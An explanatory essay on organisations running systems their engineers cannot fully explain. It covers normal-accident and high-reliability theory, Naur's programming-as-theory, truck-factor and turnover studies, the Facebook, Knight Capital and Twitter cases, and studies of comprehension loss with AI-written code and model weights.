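# Resignations, lost knowledge and internal dissent at technology companies that do not fully understand their own systems

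## Ways in which engineers can fail to understand their own system

Technology companies often run opaque systems, meaning systems that the engineers responsible for them cannot fully explain, predict or reliably control. Some are old programs whose programmers left long ago. Others are networks of services so large that no employee understands the whole. A growing number are machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

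Staff who do not fully understand their own system may disagree about how dangerous it is. Some object in meetings, some keep quiet, some resign, and some go to a regulator or a journalist. Sociologists and safety engineers have studied parts of this problem for more than forty years, in nuclear plants, on warships and at NASA. It has now come up again at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

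### Explaining, predicting and stopping

Explaining what a system did, predicting what it will do, and stopping or correcting it are separate abilities, and engineers can have any one without the other two.

More than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Afterwards, people could explain the accident quite well. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four failures interacted, each of which the operators would have handled easily on its own. But the designers had not foreseen the combination, and the operators could not control it as it unfolded. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the crew made things worse by following their training. Only the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident kept the rest of the core from melting.

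Space Shuttle engineers could predict a fault that they could not fully explain or fix. NASA had known for two decades that foam came off the external fuel tank during launch. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that engineers still did not fully understand the shedding and that every attempt to stop it had failed. Although they knew foam would come off, they could not predict which piece would hit what, and in 2003 one piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

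People can sometimes control a system without being able to explain or predict its behavior. For example, a user can restart a frozen computer without knowing why it froze or when it will freeze again. The restart ends the freeze without correcting its cause, so it is a weaker kind of control than an engineer would want. Dulac and colleagues give the related example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without listing every possible cause of a sinking, although they only limit the harm.

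People on different sides of a safety dispute can therefore both be right. For example, a manager may be right that the company can always switch the system off, while an engineer is right that nobody knows why it behaves as it does.

### Size, lost knowledge and learned behaviour

Opacity has at least three sources, and they call for different remedies.

A system may be too large for one person to understand. Each part has someone who understands it, or could after a few days with the code, but nobody understands the whole system. A company can fix this by paying a team to trace and document how the parts connect.

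In other cases, people once understood the system, but that knowledge has been lost. The opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about an artillery drill in which one man had a role that nobody could explain to an inspecting officer. A veteran of the First World War recognised that the man was holding the horses, which the army no longer had. The story may well be folklore, since the chapter takes it from Brunvand, a collector of urban legends, but programmers will know the situation from old code that everyone is afraid to delete. Both are examples of lost institutional knowledge, which is what an organization's people know, often without having written it down, about how its system works and why it was built that way. Software researchers estimate a project's exposure to such loss with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave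 too few people who know the project. If no veteran is still around to ask, someone has to work out the reasons again.

A third possibility is that nobody ever had the knowledge, because the system learned its behaviour from data. An engineer who trains a spam filter on a million sorted messages writes the training procedure, but not the rule by which the filter rejects a particular message. Today's large AI models are built the same way on a far greater scale. Engineers can't ask an author or recover a lost design document, so they have to study the finished system much as a biologist studies an organism.

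One system can suffer from all of these at once.

### Facebook's data systems

The best-documented example of opacity from size is probably Facebook's handling of personal data, since the evidence comes from a leak and from testimony in a lawsuit. In 2021, privacy engineers on the team that builds and maintains the company's advertising system wrote an internal document about the privacy laws being introduced around the world. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022), in *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*, made it public the following April on Motherboard, VICE's technology site. The engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle. They wrote that the company lacked an "adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise a regulator that it would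 not use a given kind of data for a given purpose.

European law requires that promise. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then process it in ways incompatible with them. As an example of what the rule forbids, VICE cited Facebook's practice of taking phone numbers that users had supplied to secure their accounts and feeding them to its friend-suggestion feature and to advertisers. To prevent such reuse, engineers must be able to trace each item from collection to every system that reads it. Facebook's staff called this the problem of "data lineage".

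All three abilities were weak here, though not equally. The engineers could not reliably explain where an item of data had gone, so they could not predict which systems it would reach. They had partial control over the data. Company representatives told VICE that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, but that when a user opted out of advertising uses, a flag travelled with that user's data and marked it as off limits. They said the company was investing in tools to automate the tracing. A spokesperson denied that the document showed any breach of the law, saying it left out the company's "extensive processes and controls".

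The testimony came out of a suit over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through an app. The court had ordered Facebook to hand over the data it held on the plaintiffs. The Intercept (2022) reported that the company produced mostly material any user could get from its "Download Your Information" tool, and that in 2020 the judge ruled this was too little. In March 2022 Daniel Garrie, a neutral court-appointed expert, questioned two veteran employees, engineering director Eugene Zarashaw and software engineering manager Steven Elia, about 55 of the company's subsystems.

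Garrie asked what personal data each subsystem held. "I don't believe there's a single person that exists who could answer that question," Zarashaw replied. He also could not say how to find every item tied to one account, except by assigning several teams to the advertising side alone. He did not know which systems contained data that Facebook's software had inferred about users. Garrie also asked what the download file might leave out, and Zarashaw said that finding the gaps would take more work than building the file had taken.

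He said this was because the company's engineers seldom wrote documentation or drew diagrams. "Effectively the code is its own design document often," he said, adding that this had terrified him too when he joined. But each program's code shows only what that program does with the data it receives, so an engineer who wants to learn where the data goes next has to read the other programs as well. According to the engineers, Facebook had not lost this knowledge, because for the most part nobody had ever assembled it.

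VICE's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data* reports that a spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it "shouldn't be a surprise" that no single engineer could answer every question about where the company stored each piece of information, and pointed to a comprehensive privacy programme. That is a fair reply to part of the testimony, since Zarashaw had said that no one person knew but that a significant team effort could find out.

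A better reason to treat the testimony with care is that Facebook was resisting disclosure at the time. A former employee told VICE that the confusion gave the company legal cover, since it could plausibly claim not to know what it had. In February 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria ordered Facebook and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, to pay $925,078.51 for their conduct in the case, which Meta had agreed to settle for $725 million (Carrier Management, 2023). In his order, quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Sanctions Facebook, Lawyers for Bad-Faith Discovery Fight* (2023), he described "delay, misdirection, and frivolous arguments".

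The leaked document is the stronger evidence, because its authors were writing for colleagues and not for a court. But InsideHook's *Facebook Apparently Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing With Your Personal Data* gives the document's title as "ABP Privacy Infra, Long Range Investments", and engineers who want money for a project have some reason to make the current situation look bad. Still, the two accounts come from people with different motives, and they agree on the main point, that Facebook could not readily trace its users' data through its own systems in 2021 and 2022. They do not support the claim of the privacy activist Johnny Ryan, whom VICE also quoted, that the company had no control over the data whatsoever.

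### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argued that a major accident is almost inevitable in systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack, few substitutes and no time to pause.

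The argument is that every component of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators, so designers add alarms, backups and other safeguards. In an interactively complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the people in charge. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work out what is happening. Such accidents may be very rare, but they are "normal" because they follow from the design, and trying harder will not prevent them all. Extra safeguards can also add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

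Both properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, have to be present. *Accidents, Normal* uses a dam as its example of a system with tight coupling but simple interactions. When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand the failure and still be unable to correct it. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so if a teacher is absent, someone else takes the class. A nuclear plant has both properties. Facebook's data stores are probably closer to the university, since a misdirected phone number may break the law but does not bring down the rest of the system within minutes.

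According to the theory, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that could kill hundreds of people at once, should be abandoned, scaled back or redesigned. Tight coupling requires central command, because only people at the top of the organization see the whole system and there is no time for debate, but complexity requires local judgement, because only the operators close to a fault can make sense of it. An organization can hardly have both, and Perrow's school found that managers usually chose central command.

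The theory is hard to test, partly because its users disagree about which accidents it covers. *Accidents, Normal* excludes Bhopal and Chernobyl, attributing them to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) had listed both as meeting Perrow's criteria.

Those three researchers belonged to a group, later known as high-reliability theorists, who thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on American aircraft carriers, and asked why these so seldom went wrong. The carriers are the most interesting case here because they too are hard to understand because of their size. The researchers wrote that probably no single person in the Navy was familiar with all the tasks and connections involved in flying aircraft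 off a ship. Crews had written little of this down, and nearly the entire crew changed every forty months or so. Yet by April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings of the machinery that stops the planes, and no reportable error in those settings had caused the loss of a plane.

Rochlin and colleagues attributed this to several practices. Long-serving petty officers moved between similar ships and carried their knowledge with them. Newcomers arrived continually, so almost everyone on board was teaching and learning at the same time. As many as a dozen people might listen for mistakes while crews set the arresting gear, which catches the aircraft. The lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had both the right and the duty to suspend flight operations if he saw a danger, without asking a superior first, and nobody punished him if he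 was wrong. This rule also answers part of Perrow's dilemma, because it lets local crew stop operations within a strict hierarchy.

This may not carry over to other organizations. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he overlooked ways of making systems simpler, but they are more critical of his opponents, the high-reliability researchers. They argue that the organizations these researchers praised were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to repair a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay its flights. They also quote the researchers' statement that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". By contrast, the Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, when it had just over 4,000 components in its most critical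 categories. *Organizing for Reliability* also concedes that the original studies looked at subunits, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organization.

The carrier studies can be reconciled with this criticism. No sailor knew the whole ship, but nearly every task was known to some sailor, and good communication could combine what they knew. The carriers are therefore decent evidence that an organization can safely run a system too large for any one person to understand, and can even replace its people quickly, provided that it spends heavily on training and overlap. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise. The studies are much weaker evidence about systems like the Shuttle's foam or a trained AI model, where nobody has the missing knowledge.

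### What staff can do, and the claim about departures

A sailor who halts a launch is using voice, which means objecting from inside an organization to change what it does. Exit means leaving the organization, quietly or with a public explanation. The economist Albert Hirschman made these terms standard. A whistleblower is a current or former member who tells someone able to act about conduct they think is wrong or dangerous. The categories can overlap, as when an engineer resigns and then writes to a regulator.

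Facebook's privacy engineers raised their concerns within the company when they wrote their document. Whoever passed it to Motherboard may have been a whistleblower, though the person's motives are unknown. Facebook's advertising business kept running throughout, and neither act amounted to an internal breakdown. In an internal breakdown, a company can no longer run its system or settle disputes about it, as when managers dissolve a team, rivals contest the leadership or staff stop trusting the channels for reporting problems.

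Commentary on technology companies often takes for granted that opacity, dissent and breakdown feed one another. Put as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Opacity produces disagreement about risk, because nobody can show conclusively how the system will behave.
2. The company does not settle the disagreement inside, whether by evidence, by compromise or by a decision that the dissenters accept.
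3. The people who know most about the system then leave, or the company removes them.
4. Understanding of the system falls further, which deepens the opacity and starts the sequence again.

The spiral depends on all four premises, each of which is a claim about cause and effect. The third is about which people leave, so a wave of resignations at a company with an opaque system does not by itself establish it. People also leave for money, for rival employers or out of exhaustion. The fourth depends on how much of the knowledge was held only by those who left.

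## How knowledge of a system is lost when people leave

When an engineer leaves a company, it loses whatever the engineer knew that colleagues do not know themselves and cannot find in the code or documents. Programmers have argued since at least the 1980s about how much knowledge is lost this way, and researchers have since tried to measure it.

### The theory in the programmers' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up while writing a program, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For example, a programmer who has the theory of a payroll program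 can say which pay rules each part of the code handles, why it handles them that way, and where a new rule would best fit.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer, and arranged to get group A's annotated code, written design discussions and personal advice. B then sent A its plans for the extensions. In several places, B had not used facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and had instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design. Group A's members spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

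Other programmers in B's organization later took over the compiler without A's help. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that all sorts of additions had made it useless.

His other example was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, and they could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran it at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve.

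Naur thought documents could not convey this knowledge, even in principle. To change a program well, a programmer has to see which existing feature a new demand resembles, and Naur held that nobody can write rules for spotting such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face or a tune. Newcomers therefore have to learn by working alongside people who already have the theory, much as new sailors did on the aircraft carriers.

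On this view a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can go on running and producing useful results. Its owners find out that it is dead when they ask for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. (Code that an AI model wrote may never have been alive in this sense.)

One objection is that the evidence is thin, since Naur relied on his own experience and that of people he knew. Group B might also have done better with more time to read, since the documents described the facilities it overlooked. Another objection is that Naur overstated his conclusion. He wrote that reviving a dead program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but then called revival "at best costly" and warned that the new team's theory might differ from the original. The weaker claim is much easier to believe.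 He also advised new teams to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more. That seems rash for a large system, because old code often contains fixes for problems the new team has not met yet.

Naur himself answered a different objection, that programmers can get by with a good method, meaning rules about what to do and which documents to produce. He replied that no controlled experiment had shown that such methods work. Barn and Clark later agreed with him, arguing that software engineering still concentrated too much on methods and notations.

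### Estimating a truck factor

If knowledge lives in people, a company would like to know how few of them it depends on. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised a way to compute the truck factor from a project's change history. Their program lists the source files, leaves out documentation and code from outside suppliers, merges the different names and addresses that one developer may have used, and traces every change to every file. It then scores how well each developer is likely to know each file. The score, called the degree of authorship (DOA), is

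DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number made by everyone else. Creating a file raises the developer's score as much as making nearly seven later changes to it. Other people's changes lower the score, but each further change lowers it less because of the logarithm. The weights come from earlier experiments on other systems.

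A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. A file can have several authors. The researchers chose these thresholds after inspecting 120 files by hand.

Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it ten times, while Ben has changed it six times. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.625, or about 5.41. Ben's is 3.293 + 0.984 − 0.770, or about 3.51. Ben's score is above the minimum but only 65% of Ana's, so Ana is the only author. With nine changes, he would narrowly qualify as a second author.

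Now suppose that Ana and Ben work with Chloe and Dina on a project of ten files, and that the same calculation for every file gives this result:

| Developer | Files on which she or he counts as an author | Number of files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |
| Chloe | 5, 9, 10 | 3 |
| Dina | 10 | 1 |

The algorithm removes the developer who is an author of the most files, checks how many files still have an author, and repeats this until fewer than half do. Removing Ana leaves files 1 to 4 without an author, but the other six (60%) still have one, so the algorithm also removes Ben. It then stops, because only files 5, 9 and 10 (30%) still have an author. It has removed two people, so the truck factor is 2. If Ana had been the sole author of file 5, removing her would have left exactly half the files with an author, and the algorithm would still have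 removed Ben because it stops only below half.

The researchers estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 65% had a truck factor of 2 or less, and about a third depended on a single developer. Linux had the highest, at 57, even without its driver code. The estimates can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 with the thousands of installation recipes that contributors had added, and 2 without them.

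Avelino and colleagues then surveyed the projects' developers and used the answers from 62 projects. Among the clear answers, 84% agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified the main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them. Most of those who disagreed said that someone else could take over. So the method seems fairly good at finding the people who wrote the code, but much less reliable at predicting whether a project could cope without them.

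This is roughly what one would expect, since the formula counts changes to files, not understanding. It would miss a reviewer who remembers why the team rejected three other designs, or an AI safety researcher who tests a model but writes little of its code. A developer of libgdx, a tool for making games, objected that the real worry is losing institutional memory, which no automatic system can account for unless all of a project's communication is public. The formula can also overstate what people still know. A developer of the programming language Clojure pointed out that if code is old enough, even its author has to approach it with "essentially fresh eyes". This is also a problem for Naur's account, because a team can forget its theory without anyone leaving.

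The survey also asked what would soften the loss of the main developers. Respondents mentioned documentation most often, 36 times against 15 for an active community. This is some evidence against Naur's view, although developers may recommend documentation without having tested it. One project, homebrew-cask, had just lost its only truck-factor developer and was doing fine. A member credited thorough documentation but also, as Naur would have advised, colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules.

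### Projects that lost their core developers

A truck factor is a prediction, but Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when the developers actually left. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* covers 1,932 popular GitHub projects. In 315 of them (16%), every truck-factor developer had stopped contributing, meaning that each one's last contribution came at least a year before the project's most recent one. Of these projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person learned enough of the code to join the truck-factor group. In 86% of the surviving projects, only one new person did so.

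In 41% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had made their first contribution after the old team left. If Naur's strict claim applied to these projects, that should have been nearly impossible. He could reply that the newcomers may have learned from minor contributors who were still around, or that they built a new theory. Both are plausible, but the second reply makes the claim much less important in practice, because users may not care whose theory the maintainers have as long as someone can fix the software.

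The researchers wrote to the new core developers and got 33 replies. The most common reason for stepping in was that they used the software themselves (53%), while 34% wanted to contribute to open source and 16% wanted to keep the project from ending. Seven named lack of time as an obstacle, five named trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, and only three named a lack of experience. These answers may make recovery look easier than it is, because the researchers could not survey people who had tried to understand an abandoned project and given up.

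It is also hard to say why the other 187 projects failed to recover. Some may have lost knowledge that nobody could rebuild, and others may have stopped attracting people with the time to work on them.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects, most of them less popular. Their results hardly support the paper's full title, which calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities. Nearly 90% of the projects had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those had found a new core developer. Nourry and colleagues call core developers vital to a project's longevity, and they do not argue that a loss this common cannot be a crisis. Their figures do show that losing the core team is common, at least among small projects, most of which relied on one person.

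Popularity alone may not explain the gap between 16% and 90%. The 2019 definition would not count a project as having lost anyone if all work stopped on the same day, because no later contribution would show that others had carried on. The 2024 paper looks at each developer year by year and seems to count such projects. The two studies also disagree about which projects recover. In the 2019 study, the surviving projects tended to be younger than the others when their core developers left, but in the 2024 study they tended to be older.

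Both studies treat a year of inactivity as a departure, which is sometimes wrong. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (Calefato, Gerosa and colleagues, 2021) followed core developers in 18 open-source organizations and found that all of them took breaks. Those who stopped for a year or more still had about a 21 to 26% chance of returning. Some of the teams in these studies had therefore probably only paused and later brought their knowledge back to the project.

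### Turnover and defects in companies

Unlike these projects, a company can pay someone to take over abandoned code, but if its code is secret, users can't volunteer to do so.

The best-known company study is Audris Mockus's study of a large telephone-switching project at Avaya, a communications company, which Aranda (2011) reviewed in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. Mockus found that customers were more likely to report defects in code that had recently lost developers. The arrival of newcomers made no such difference, perhaps because they started on simple tasks. His measures of organizational change, which covered more than departures, explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, but the code's technical complexity mattered more.

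In *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) then applied the same model to Google's Chrome browser and got the opposite result. After they adjusted for the number of developers who shared each part of the code, more leavers and more joiners were both associated with fewer defects, which they had not expected. They note that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing and that layoffs were common there at the time, while the Chrome team was growing fast.

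That contrast may well explain the difference. A growing team usually has someone to take over, whereas a round of layoffs may remove both the expert and the obvious successor. But neither study was an experiment, and a product's struggles may cause both its defects and the loss of its staff.

Other studies do not settle the matter. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) used eight measures of organization to predict which components of Windows Vista would fail. One was the number of engineers who had worked on a component and since left the company. Together the eight predicted failures better than the usual measures based on the code itself, but this does not show how much the departures contributed. *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues) studied five open-source projects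 and found that the work of newcomers was associated with lower quality, which differs from what Mockus found at Avaya.

*Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (Shafiq, Mayr-Dorn and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence that knowledge is lost. The researchers used what developers wrote about problems in 518 open-source projects to estimate which topics each person knew. When someone who knew a topic especially well left abruptly, the rest of the team tended to become less familiar with it. The researchers also tried their method on a project at Dynatrace, a software company, and judged it useful there.

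Shafiq and colleagues cite earlier work which found that projects with more orphaned code, meaning code whose last editor has left, have more defects. They also cite interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies, which found that an expert's temporary absence could do as much damage as a resignation, because urgent problems could not wait for the expert to return. Some people who had left permanently, however, were still willing to answer questions.

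### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of code that it had stopped using nine years earlier. This seems to be a clear case of lost knowledge. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, settled its case. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

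Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg did this too, and a counter stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router. After this change Power Peg would no longer stop once it had filled an order, but the programmers did not retest it.

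In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag, or software switch, that had once activated it. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure at Knight required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks.

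Senior staff saw shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013).

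The regulator's findings do not attribute the episode to staff departures. People at Knight knew in 2012 that Power Peg existed, since they intended to delete it. They apparently did not know that it could no longer stop itself, though retesting in 2005 could have revealed this. In the regulator's view, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. A second technician could have noticed the missing file without the deep understanding of the router that Naur calls a theory. The attempted repair is better evidence of poor understanding. The team had to diagnose a fast, tightly coupled system while it was losing money, and made the problem worse by reverting to an earlier version that looked safe.

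### Twitter after the staff cuts

Twitter is a better test of what happens when people leave, because so many left at once. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, and about a week later it laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. In mid-November he told the rest to commit to "extremely hardcore" work or take severance, and many more left. In April 2023 he told the BBC that about 1,500 people remained. Some engineers had warned reporters in November that the site would start breaking within weeks, and many users posted farewells in case it went down.

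Twitter stayed up, even under the very heavy traffic of the football World Cup, which began a few days after the ultimatum. But it had failures in the following months. On 8 February 2023 Twitter stopped many users from posting, telling them they had passed a daily limit. On 6 March links and images stopped working for a while. Musk blamed a small change to the interface that other programs use to exchange data with Twitter, and called the code "extremely brittle for no good reason". The newsletter Platformer reported that the company had put only one reliability engineer on that project.

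According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk hurriedly moved servers out of a Sacramento data centre around Christmas 2022 and learned only afterwards that Twitter's software contained some 70,000 hard-coded references to the site. He later called the move a mistake.

These two failures fit Naur's account quite well, because both began when someone changed the system. He would also have predicted that a program could keep running after most of its team had left. But Twitter was not dead in his sense, because the remaining staff, about a fifth of the former number, repaired the March failure the same day and kept adding features. Enough of them evidently understood enough of the system, or could work it out from the code. They also inherited automatic safeguards earlier engineers had built, which may have given them more time.

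It is hard to say how much of the breakage came from the cuts. Twitter had outages before Musk bought it, and its former security chief, Peiter Zatko, had complained of serious weaknesses months earlier. Without the company's internal incident records, outsiders cannot tell whether failures became more frequent or journalists just paid more attention. The case is evidence against the idea that losing most of the staff would bring the service down within weeks, but it is much weaker evidence against slow decay, which took years to damage Naur's compiler.

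## Software and models that no engineer ever understood

The engineers who stayed at Twitter could read code that a colleague had once understood. But companies now also run code that an AI model wrote and no employee has studied closely, and frontier AI companies train models whose behaviour nobody has fully explained. These gaps can appear without any resignations, because the companies never had the knowledge.

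### AI-written code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The companies measured these shares themselves, and they also sell tools that write code. The figures do not show how much of the code an engineer read before accepting it.

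Some staff admit that they read very little code. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote these remarks to argue for a new kind of audit, so the remarks may not be typical.

If Naur was right that programmers come to understand a program by writing it, people who only give instructions and approve the result should understand less. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that they do.

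Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers a task with a programming library that was new to them and randomly chose who would use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a test without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not finished the task significantly faster. The gap in scores was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one in a hundred such trials (p = 0.010). The developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

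That trial measured how well people learned an unfamiliar tool. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood their own program. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. About half worked with an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Afterwards the students had to answer questions they had not been told to expect, such as what a piece of their own code was for or how the page would change if someone altered it.

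The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on the questions. The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from working code. Once the researchers adjusted for that, the agent group did worse. Students who automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand less. Most students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less.

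These students worked for under an hour with GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A better model may write clearer code, or it may give people even less reason to read the code. Working developers reported something similar in the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). They said that with AI they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do, but they noticed little difference in finding and fixing bugs.

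### Review at one software company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

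The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold and a company-wide trend accounted for the rest of the increase. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

Reviewers could not keep up. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and each reviewer handled roughly twice as many pull requests as before. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on about 21%, down from about 39%.

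He and colleagues did not test what anyone understood, and a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add. But review is one way a second person gets to know a piece of code. If the listed author did not write the code and nobody else read it, perhaps no one knows it. The truck-factor formula would not detect this, because it could count someone as a file's main author even if they had an AI model write the file and never read it.

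So far, this does not seem to have harmed the company. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and after AI-written work, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that their measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Naur's compiler took about ten years to decay, so a study of just over two years cannot rule out similar decay here.

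AI also helped much less with old code. Output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the researchers could not distinguish the smaller increase from no effect. Part of the gap may exist because the reasons behind old code were never written down, but the older repositories also use older technology.

Open-source projects may have a similar problem. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests in the projects it covers came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review.

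As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a finished piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI, much as in a thesis examination. If nobody on the team could explain the design and what the code does, work that depends on it would stop until someone could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no frontier AI company that has to meet such a test. They would not expect contributors to explain why a trained model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the industry can.

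### What a company has when it has the weights

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely, and it repeats this step an enormous number of times. In later stages, it rewards whole answers or actions.

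If a model refuses to delete a file, a company that holds its weights can rerun the calculation and list every multiplication that led to the refusal. But no weight has a label such as "refuse", and the same weight also plays a part in answers about cooking and French grammar. An engineer at Facebook who read enough programs could eventually find out where a phone number went, but reading enough weights does not explain a refusal in the same way. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI is "grown more than designed". He compares the study of models to neuroscience, where researchers find small mechanisms but cannot fully describe how the whole works.

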